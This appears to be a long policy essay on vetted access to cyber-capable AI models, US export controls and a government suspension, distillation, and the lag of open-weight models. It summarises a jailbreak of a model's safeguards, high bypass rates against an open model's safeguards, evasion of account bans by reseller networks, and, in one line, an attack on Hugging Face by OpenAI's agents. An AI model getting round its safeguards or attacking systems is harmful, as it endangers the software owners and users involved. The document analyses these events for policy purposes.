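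According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Accounts of the model's work on Linux differ. CyberScoop reported that it had developed working attacks for 948 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, whereas TechCrunch described patches for 948 potential issues. CyberScoop's claim is stronger, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real, whereas a potential issue may turn out to be harmless. CyberScoop also reported that the software's owners had patched all the flaws.

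TechCrunch reported that the Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per issue. A large company can easily afford that, but so can a government that has a comparable model and wants to attack other people's computers.

The totals don't measure how much the restricted models contributed. To measure that, somebody would have to search the same software with the best public model and compare the results. Anthropic found that weaker models could match Fable 5 in the jailbreak case, which suggests that the difference is sometimes small.

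Two days after announcing the October figures, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It said that finding flaws was easier than verifying them, and that maintainers of open-source software and critical infrastructure were badly short of resources. This admission is more informative than the totals because Anthropic had a strong incentive to present Glasswing as a success.

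Both companies now offer more than access to a model. Anthropic gives open-source projects free, regular security scans, and in August its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for similar work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits. The credits pay for using the models, so they help less where too few people can test and install repairs.

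Organisations outside the programmes can also benefit. An approved security firm may apply to use Anthropic's models on behalf of its customers, who receive a report or repaired code but never instruct the model themselves. A similar arrangement would suit the water company. Access through a firm weakens the objection that vetted access protects only large organisations, provided that small ones can afford the firm's fees.

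### The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, outsiders got around Project Glasswing's access restrictions and reached the model through a contractor's environment. That environment already had access, so they did not need to cheat the vetting process or find a clever prompt.

The case resembles the LLaMA leak of 2023, except that these outsiders had no copy of the weights and used a connection that Anthropic could close. The provider of a hosted model can cut off unauthorised users, although those users keep the answers they have already received.

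More users mean more accounts to steal and more employees to trick. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance per year that somebody else will take over each user's access, independently of the others. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is then about 5% for 50 users (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) and about 63% for 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Glasswing's 200 or so organisations are moving to a tier that allows up to 25 users each. If they all filled every place, there would be about 5,000 users, and the chance would be over 99%.

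A break-in at one contractor can expose many accounts at once, so compromises are not independent. For the same average risk per user, this clustering makes a year without any compromise more likely but each incident worse. A provider with thousands of approved users still has to plan for stolen access. Anthropic requires Defense users' API keys, the codes that let software connect to the model, to expire within seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful. From 15 December 2026, the company will not allow API keys in that tier at all.

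### Defenders without access

A smaller group of vetted users is easier to protect but leaves out more defenders. The American cybersecurity agency CISA, which helps protect federal networks and the country's infrastructure, reportedly lacked access to Mythos while technology companies were already using it. If so, the omission was hard to justify on grounds of trust, and it suggests that a company choosing partners quickly may not choose the ones most people depend on.

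Hugging Face's staff could not use the leading models while they were responding to the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to Alex Goller of the security company Illumio. He told Infosecurity Magazine that Daybreak Blue solves this problem. It does so only for organisations that apply before they need it, because a team responding to a break-in can't easily wait even two days for a decision.

Some security researchers told TechCrunch that Blue is still too restrictive and puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Programmers made the same complaint about 40-bit keys, and its strength here depends on how good the open models are. Anthropic's rules create a similar problem for people who work alone, because they cannot get Red Team Access, the lowest tier that covers writing exploits. Researchers often have to write an exploit to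 convince a manufacturer that a flaw is real.

Some applicants can do little to qualify. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share its access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police. These precautions are sensible, since an honest security firm may have to obey a dishonest government. But they mean that a hospital's security team can fail the check because of the country it works in, however good its intentions and record.

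## American export controls on AI models, January 2025 to July 2026

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the first American export control written for model weights, which was never enforced. In June 2026, the government did use export law against particular models, but it targeted a hosted service whose users never received the weights.

### The diffusion rule

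The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, dealt mostly with advanced chips, but it also required a licence to send some model weights abroad. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule covered closed weights, meaning those the developer had not published, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ calculations. That was about 2.6 times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024. The Commerce Department believed that no existing model had reached the threshold but expected the best ones to do so soon.

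The controls exempted published weights and closed models built from a published model with limited extra training. A closed model was also exempt if it was trained with less computing than the strongest open model. For example, if somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, companies could freely export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, even though it was over the threshold.

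The department judged that the economic and social benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for now. It exempted the weaker closed models because an adversary would have no reason to steal one when it could download a better one for free. This improved on the encryption rules, which did not require officials to consider whether foreigners could get the same thing elsewhere (condition 3). But the amount of computing used to train a model is a crude measure of what it can do, since an efficient developer can make a better model with less. Oddly, a company needed a licence to send its strongest closed model to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish the weights for everyone in the world.

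The rule included a form of vetted access for copies of the weights. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), companies with headquarters in certain listed countries could receive controlled weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met set security standards, outside China and the other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials can check a company's headquarters and security much more easily than its intentions. Under the rule, the United States also claimed authority over weights that foreigners had trained abroad on controlled American chips.

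Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling its policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", but it did not repeal it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors dated 12 May 2026, found that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the announcement was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress.

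The government had an unused control on model weights available when it acted against Anthropic exactly a month later. It chose a different measure, probably because controlling the export of weights does little to stop foreigners from using a model that runs in an American data centre.

### Foreign nationals inside the country

Under the deemed-export rule, as Lawfare explains, anyone who releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, even in conversation, has exported it to that person's home country. For example, an American engineer who shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague in California has exported it to India. The restriction on cryptographers' talks to audiences that included foreigners rested on similar reasoning. The diffusion rule had exempted some deemed exports of model weights, but the order of June 2026 exempted none.

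The Commerce Department normally publishes a draft of a new export rule and waits for comments. It can avoid this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. A chip maker can comply by cancelling some shipments, but the provider of a hosted model has to know the nationality of everyone who uses it.

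The provider's business customers have the same problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for them, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a company may connect a model to its internal tools and let foreign employees or contractors use it without logging in to the provider. Some tools also switch to the newest model automatically, so a company could start exporting without deciding to.

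### From the launch to the order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes it as a voluntary arrangement in which developers offer the government their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order also gave officials until August to create standard tests for the security risks of new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, so the government had no agreed test when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order.

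Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Like their successors, they were one model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5 was for partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. It said none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

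Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then found a narrower bypass that let Fable 5 find software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted the administration's requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

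The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes it as an "is informed" letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The order required Anthropic to get an individual licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees, some of whom may have helped build the models.

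The order formally required licences, but Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and it could not apply for a licence for each foreign user. It also could not limit access to Americans only, because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone and left its older ones running. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had set a script to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Its last reply came shortly before 10 p.m., so the worldwide shutdown was complete a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

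### How the controls ended

On 18 June a bipartisan group of House members asked Lutnick to justify the order's legal and technical basis, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. By then senior people from Anthropic were negotiating with the Commerce Department. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

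The department restored access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to approved partners, and Bove puts their number at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. That was fewer than the roughly 200 organisations that had been using Mythos models through Glasswing earlier in the month, and the government now decided which ones had access. Restoring the model with fewer safeguards before the one with more makes sense if vetting a hundred known organisations is more reliable than filtering the general public's use.

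On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

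Anthropic said that, for its part of the settlement, it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised to let government experts test new models and their safeguards before broad release, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to give staff and computing power to joint research. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation.

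None of the published terms dealt with nationality. Axios noted that it was unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out, and from 1 July foreign nationals could use Fable 5 like anyone else. The government had used a law about foreigners to get a filter repaired. A nationality rule fit the danger poorly, because a jailbreak is just as useful to an American criminal, but officials could use export law the same day.

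The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The model that customers got back was therefore slightly less useful, for Americans as well as everyone else.

### The government's case

The government never published its evidence and gave no details of the security concern in its letter to Anthropic. Officials publicly expressed a general fear that foreign armies or intelligence services, especially China's and Russia's, would get past the safeguards and misuse the models. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

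An export lawyer makes a fuller case in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and debate the technical merits afterwards. This reasoning is sound for a file of weights but weaker for a hosted model, because the provider can cut a user off later. Still, an attacker who obtained a serious exploit during two weeks of debate would keep it, so officials who did not yet know how far the bypass went had some reason to act before the weekend.

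The length of the suspension is harder to justify than the suspension itself. If the bypass gave no more help than older models did, as Anthropic claims, a few days of testing could probably have shown that. If it gave more, the government has not explained how, even after Anthropic fixed the bypass.

### Anthropic's account and other criticism

On the evening of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over such a finding, nobody could release new ones. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted an open, fair process that was set out in law and based on technical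 facts.

Anthropic had a great deal at stake, as it had recently filed for a stock-market listing and investors valued it at $965 billion. Its first statement mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Its account of 30 June also included the more worrying part of Amazon's report, the demonstration of an exploit. In Anthropic's tests, eight other models reproduced that demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model outside the government's reach. Anyone with Amazon's report could repeat those tests, which makes them better evidence than Anthropic's general assurances. Anthropic also said that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, considered its safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but that is Anthropic's summary of the centre's opinion.

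The two sides had no common way to measure how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score jailbreaks on how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how little effort they take to use, and how easily others can find them. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, since Anthropic itself described the technique as little more than a request to fix some code. A score would have made clear which part the two sides disagreed about, though it would not have settled the dispute. The plan's weakness is that the companies under inspection are writing the scale.

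The legal criticism concerns how the department imposed the controls. According to HEAL Security, Lutnick's letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. The Harvard Law Review essay, which doubts that using a hosted model counts as an export, considers two other routes. The department could have argued that some of the models' answers were controlled technology, since users plainly receive those, but the letter named only the two models and identified no such answers. In principle, the department could also have put the models on its public list of controlled items, but it would have had to describe them by what they are or can do, and the listing would probably have covered rival models with the same abilities.

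Critics could also doubt the motive. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) writes of "bad blood" between the people involved, both public and private. There is no public proof that the quarrel influenced the order, but outsiders cannot rule it out, because the order came in a secret letter to one company with no stated test (condition 5).

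Forecast International also doubted that the order would survive a court challenge, partly because the government had used its authority in such an improvised way. The settlement came before any judge had decided whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model is an export.

### OpenAI's limited release

The administration soon asked OpenAI to restrict access to a model too, this time without issuing an order. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again, OpenAI announced that it would at first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI expected to widen access in the following weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

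The request was informal, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products in one evening, so its compliance is hard to call voluntary. The executive order had envisaged developers choosing to show their models to the government before release. Within four weeks, officials were approving the first customers of two leading companies, although no statute required companies to get this approval.

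This episode is a purer case of vetted access than the order on Anthropic, because OpenAI did not have to withdraw anything from the public and the government chose partners one by one instead of excluding foreigners as a class. But there is no public account of how it chose them, so outsiders cannot judge how well the selection met condition 1, telling good users from bad.

### The parallel with the 1990s

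Commentators compared the June order with the export rules on encryption almost immediately. Their strongest point is that both policies restricted access by nationality or location, which software could not easily check. Under the encryption rules, browser makers produced a weaker edition for export, but many other firms sold the weaker product to everyone. Anthropic had a few hours to comply and no way to tell which customers were foreigners, so it treated them all as foreigners. In both cases Americans lost access to technology they were legally entitled to use. The security experts whose open letter EFF cited made this complaint.

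A less obvious similarity is that the government relaxed both sets of controls in return for promises. Between 1996 and 1998 companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop key recovery, which Congress had never required. In 2026 Anthropic regained its market after promising closer cooperation on testing and security, which the executive order had left voluntary. Diffie and Landau thought officials used the encryption rules at least as much for their effect at home as abroad. It is reasonable to suspect the same of the June order, because its lasting results were commitments about all of Anthropic's users and future models, and none were specifically about foreigners.

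Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. There was similar distrust of American encryption in the 1990s, and some foreign companies used it to win sales. Because a leading AI model is so expensive to build, the European reaction may produce few actual rivals. Businesses can respond more cheaply by keeping a second supplier ready.

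The restriction on Fable 5 worked, unlike the restrictions on PGP. After receiving a letter, the company withdrew the model from every country in an evening, and about 18 days later it could restore access just as easily. No letter could have withdrawn PGP in this way. A government can enforce an order against a hosted model, at least when the provider is within its jurisdiction and obeys.

The shutdown provides little evidence about the longer-term predictions. It lasted eighteen days, which was too short for foreign competitors to train an equal model, and nobody could evade the restrictions to use the service because it wasn't running. The shutdown also cannot show how much misuse the order prevented. If Anthropic is right about the other models, which stayed on sale, a foreign attacker could have used them throughout to get what the Amazon researchers had obtained.

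### A rule on chips instead of models

The government did not turn the June order into a general rule on models. On 19 November 2026, a new regulation formally repealed most of the diffusion rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this included the entry on model weights. After that, American export law had no standing entry written for AI models, but the Commerce Department kept its power to send letters.

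Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been able to rent them in other countries. The new regulation requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours of H100 time to train, so 750 chips working at the same efficiency would have needed more than four and a half years.

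Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now also need licences, with some exceptions. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

This rule is meant to stop foreign rivals from training models equal to American ones, so it is aimed at condition 3. Unlike the June order, it does not regulate who may use a finished American model. It cannot affect models that Chinese companies have already trained or weights they have already published.

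## Rival, copied and openly released models, 2025 and 2026

Vetting a provider's customers does not stop people from getting the same capability from another supplier. Condition 3, that nobody else supplies the capability, depends on rivals, who can develop it themselves, copy it through distillation, or steal the weights.

### Independent development

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, counts both models among the largest jumps in the ability to attack computers since the institute began testing in 2023. Sixteen days is too short to copy a model, so OpenAI must already have been working towards the same abilities. Researchers outside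 GCHQ likewise rediscovered public-key cryptography without a leak, though it took them several years.

A second company with similar safeguards, such as OpenAI, weakens condition 3 only a little, because it could also refuse dangerous requests and vet its users. The condition fails completely if a rival publishes equally capable weights. China is the most likely source of such weights. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*.

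### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had got access anyway through resellers who run large networks of false accounts. According to the report, the three drew more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts, and MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges.

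That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer might easily reach. The individual requests looked harmless too, with a typical one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all targeting a few skills such as programming. Closing accounts helped little because the resellers opened new ones, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within a day.

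A developer can train its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers, or it can have the stronger model write practice tasks and grade the weaker model's attempts. Anthropic saw DeepSeek using Claude as a grader.

Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses and other request data. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check these records, and Anthropic had long supported the chip controls that it said the findings justified. None of the three companies had publicly answered the accusations when TechInformed reported them. The figures measure how much the companies took, so even if accurate, they do not show how much the companies' models improved as a result.

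The accusation became a diplomatic matter in July. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and that even sceptics rated it about equal to the best public models of early 2026. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. He added that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Within hours the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to impose sanctions and add Moonshot to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to a foreign company. Stout points out that such a listing would not stop anyone from downloading K3.

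The dates make part of the accusation hard to accept. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days when K3 came out, because of the June shutdown. Copying in that time could have improved the last stages of K3's training, but it can hardly explain the whole model unless Moonshot had earlier access.

In a joint test by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), K3 failed to gain full control through any of 41 flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The leading American models, with their filters switched off, succeeded with 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so a developer distilling its models would get few answers of that kind to train on. If so, the filters on a public model also slow the copying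 of its restricted abilities. But K3 would show the same weakness if its developer had copied nothing and had neglected computer security.

### Theft of weights

Theft is the least publicly documented of these routes. LLaMA leaked after Meta had given complete copies to approved users, so the leak didn't require a break-in. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 could use the model but did not get its weights.

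A government that stole a model's weights would have good reason to hide the theft and run the model in private. The shortage of known cases is therefore weak evidence of how often theft happens.

This also limits what anyone can learn from measurements of lead time, which count only models that developers have announced or released. Models that a state had stolen, or had built itself and kept secret, would not be counted.

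### How long the lead lasts

Researchers usually measure the lag by testing an open-weight model, finding an earlier closed model that did about as well, and counting the time between their releases. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, just below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. Epoch AI gives K2.6 an uncertainty range of 148 to 159, so an average over several models is more reliable than any single pair. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January.

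AISI tested how well two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, could carry out computer attacks. It used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, but on the long attack it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has few such networks.

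Other measurements give similar results. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different general index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applies Epoch AI's method to computer security alone and covers GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

| Source | Date | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
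| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Computer attacks, two models | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Computer security, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI warns that its results do not measure other capabilities, such as biology, or predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. All these figures describe the past, when the best open model of June resembled a closed model of the previous winter. The next gap will be the same only if open and closed models keep improving at the same pace.

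### Whether anyone matched Mythos Preview

If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one should have matched Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November 2026. People in the field expected it to take longer. In June, Z.ai's chief executive talked of reaching that class in six to nine months, according to LatestLY's *Beijing-Based Z.ai Launches GLM 5.2 Open-Weight Model*. In SC Media's July article *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits.

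Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because it thought the model was too good at hacking to release immediately. The weights therefore became available a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's own researchers concluded on 29 September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), the main result was that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the Chrome test and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be chance. A smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws, one of them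 in Chrome, into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight models look dangerous. But it also has an interest in Mythos Preview looking unique, and this finding makes that model look less unique.

Broader tests are less clear. Counting back from August, Barry's lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multistage attacks at least once, its best result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source programs. About 80% of the successes examined relied partly on code it had memorized in training, so such tests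 can overstate a model's skill at finding new flaws. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too.

By July, Kimi K3 had partly caught up with Mythos Preview. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

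So the restriction on writing browser exploits gained a little under five months, while the lead in attacking whole networks may have lasted longer. For simpler work there was hardly any lead. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that in April the security company AISLE gave eight models the piece of code containing a flaw that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. All eight spotted the flaw, including a small open model. The test skipped the much harder step of finding the right piece of code in a whole operating system.

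By August Anthropic's vetted users also had a better model, Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own unverified scores on the exploit test, which were 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. A provider that keeps improving its restricted model can stay ahead indefinitely, but every capability it once restricted still becomes available to others after a few months, and an attacker may not need anything newer.

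The open copy also has weak safeguards. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude.

### Whether chip controls lengthen the lead

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to lengthen this lead. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that Chinese developers train with much less computing. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, and training GPT-5 took about eleven times as many. Yet K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index in January 2026, close to the 150.0 that GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. A chip shortage could explain the smaller training run, but it apparently did not delay Moonshot for long.

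Anthropic thinks this comparison makes the controls look weaker than they are. If Chinese developers caught up partly by copying, their progress does not show that they can do without American chips. Copying at scale also takes chips, to train on the answers and to run the practice tasks. The allegation about servers in Thailand fits this view, since Moonshot would have had little reason to use them if ordinary chips were good enough. It also suggests that companies can get around the controls, which the November rule on data centres abroad tries to prevent.

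Stout calls the controls "expensive speed bumps". He argues that they have pushed Chinese firms towards domestic chips, which may be a generation behind but are improving, and that China can make up for weaker chips with more electricity. He cites a study of a 2007 American export rule. The study found that imports of the controlled goods fell at first, but that the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents. Just Security accepts that controls raise costs and cause delays, especially for chip-making equipment, but doubts that they can still determine who leads in AI.

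Epoch AI's general figure for the lag rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's figure for computer attacks fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven. These trends don't settle how much the controls have lengthened the lag, because nobody can observe what it would have been without them. The controls have probably added some months, since training a leading model takes so many chips, but there is no sign that they have added years.

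They also don't help much after a release, because running a finished model is cheap. AISI estimated that a full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What a few months are worth

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). A new capability appears first in a few expensive models, then gets cheaper until almost anyone can have it. Permanently preventing that spread would require increasingly intrusive controls as the price fell. She would rather accept that the capability will spread and use the time before it does to make society less vulnerable.

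*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for non-proliferation, drawing on the control of weapons of mass destruction. It says governments should know where advanced chips are and stop smuggling, developers should protect their weights from theft, and models should have safeguards against misuse. The argument is strongest when applied to terrorists, because fear of retaliation may deter a government from attacking but would not deter a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

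Both approaches call for guarding the weights in the short run, but they differ on what to do when a rival publishes its own. Nobody can recall GLM-5.3, so non-proliferation can now apply only to the next dangerous capability, and it needs China's cooperation to work. Toner's approach already assumes that rivals will publish. Its weakness is that the buffer lasts only until they do, even if defenders haven't finished preparing.

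Anthropic tested the idea in practice with Mythos Preview, and admitted in October that the risk had not fallen enough. One difficulty is that a repair can help attackers before it reaches users. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a security repair before it sends out the update, so an attacker can study the repair to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Every time, it built an attack before users had the update. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer. When restricted models find many flaws, the resulting repairs can therefore give attackers with open models more to work from, unless software makers shorten the delay before users get the update. Mozilla could do that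 in months, but owners of hospital equipment or factory controls that rarely get updates would need much longer.

### Wide distribution and the exception for biology

Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects the idea that a few trusted users should have the lead. According to Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he championed a "balance of power as the foundation of safety" in a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article. In his view, if everyone has strong AI, the law-abiding majority can use it to hold off the few who want to do harm, and no government or company can dominate the rest.

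Computer security offers some support for this. In July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off OpenAI's agents when its staff could not use the leading hosted ones. Stout argues that billions of devices need protection that a $200-a-month subscription will never provide, and that free models running locally could check messages for fraud or search records for signs of a break-in.

Open Forum replies that nothing guarantees a stable balance among 8.3 billion people, and that much damage could occur before one emerges. The evidence on patching supports the second point. Attackers can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may take a year to replace a vulnerable system. A staggered release helps defenders through the first months, though wide access may well favour them in the long run.

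Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from his argument. Open Forum takes this as a sign that the whole strategy is unreliable. That seems unfair, because the human body cannot be repaired the way software can. A software repair costs almost nothing to copy, and the AI that finds a flaw can help write the repair. Giving everyone a model that understands viruses would not make anyone immune, so good users could not protect people from a bad one just by outnumbering him.

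The timing also differs. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extraordinarily fast, but a lead of four to seven months would still have run out before the first injection, and most of the world waited many months more for doses. The vaccine's developers also knew which virus they were fighting. Defenders who have only been warned that an AI could help make some new pathogen cannot start on a vaccine. They can stockpile masks, improve ventilation, monitor sewage for unfamiliar viruses and get DNA manufacturers to screen orders, but most of this takes years and public money.

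It isn't clear how much lead is left in dangerous biology. AISI's figure of four to seven months is for computer attacks, and there is no comparable public figure for biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models already beat PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and at troubleshooting laboratory work. Troubleshooting is close to the help that Amodei fears an AI tutor could give.

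The exemption would also be hard to apply to open-weight models. Users can remove a model's refusals, so a developer who wanted to publish the weights but withhold dangerous biological knowledge would have to leave that knowledge out of the training and hope that nobody added it back.

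## When the AI, the trusted user or the gatekeeper is the danger

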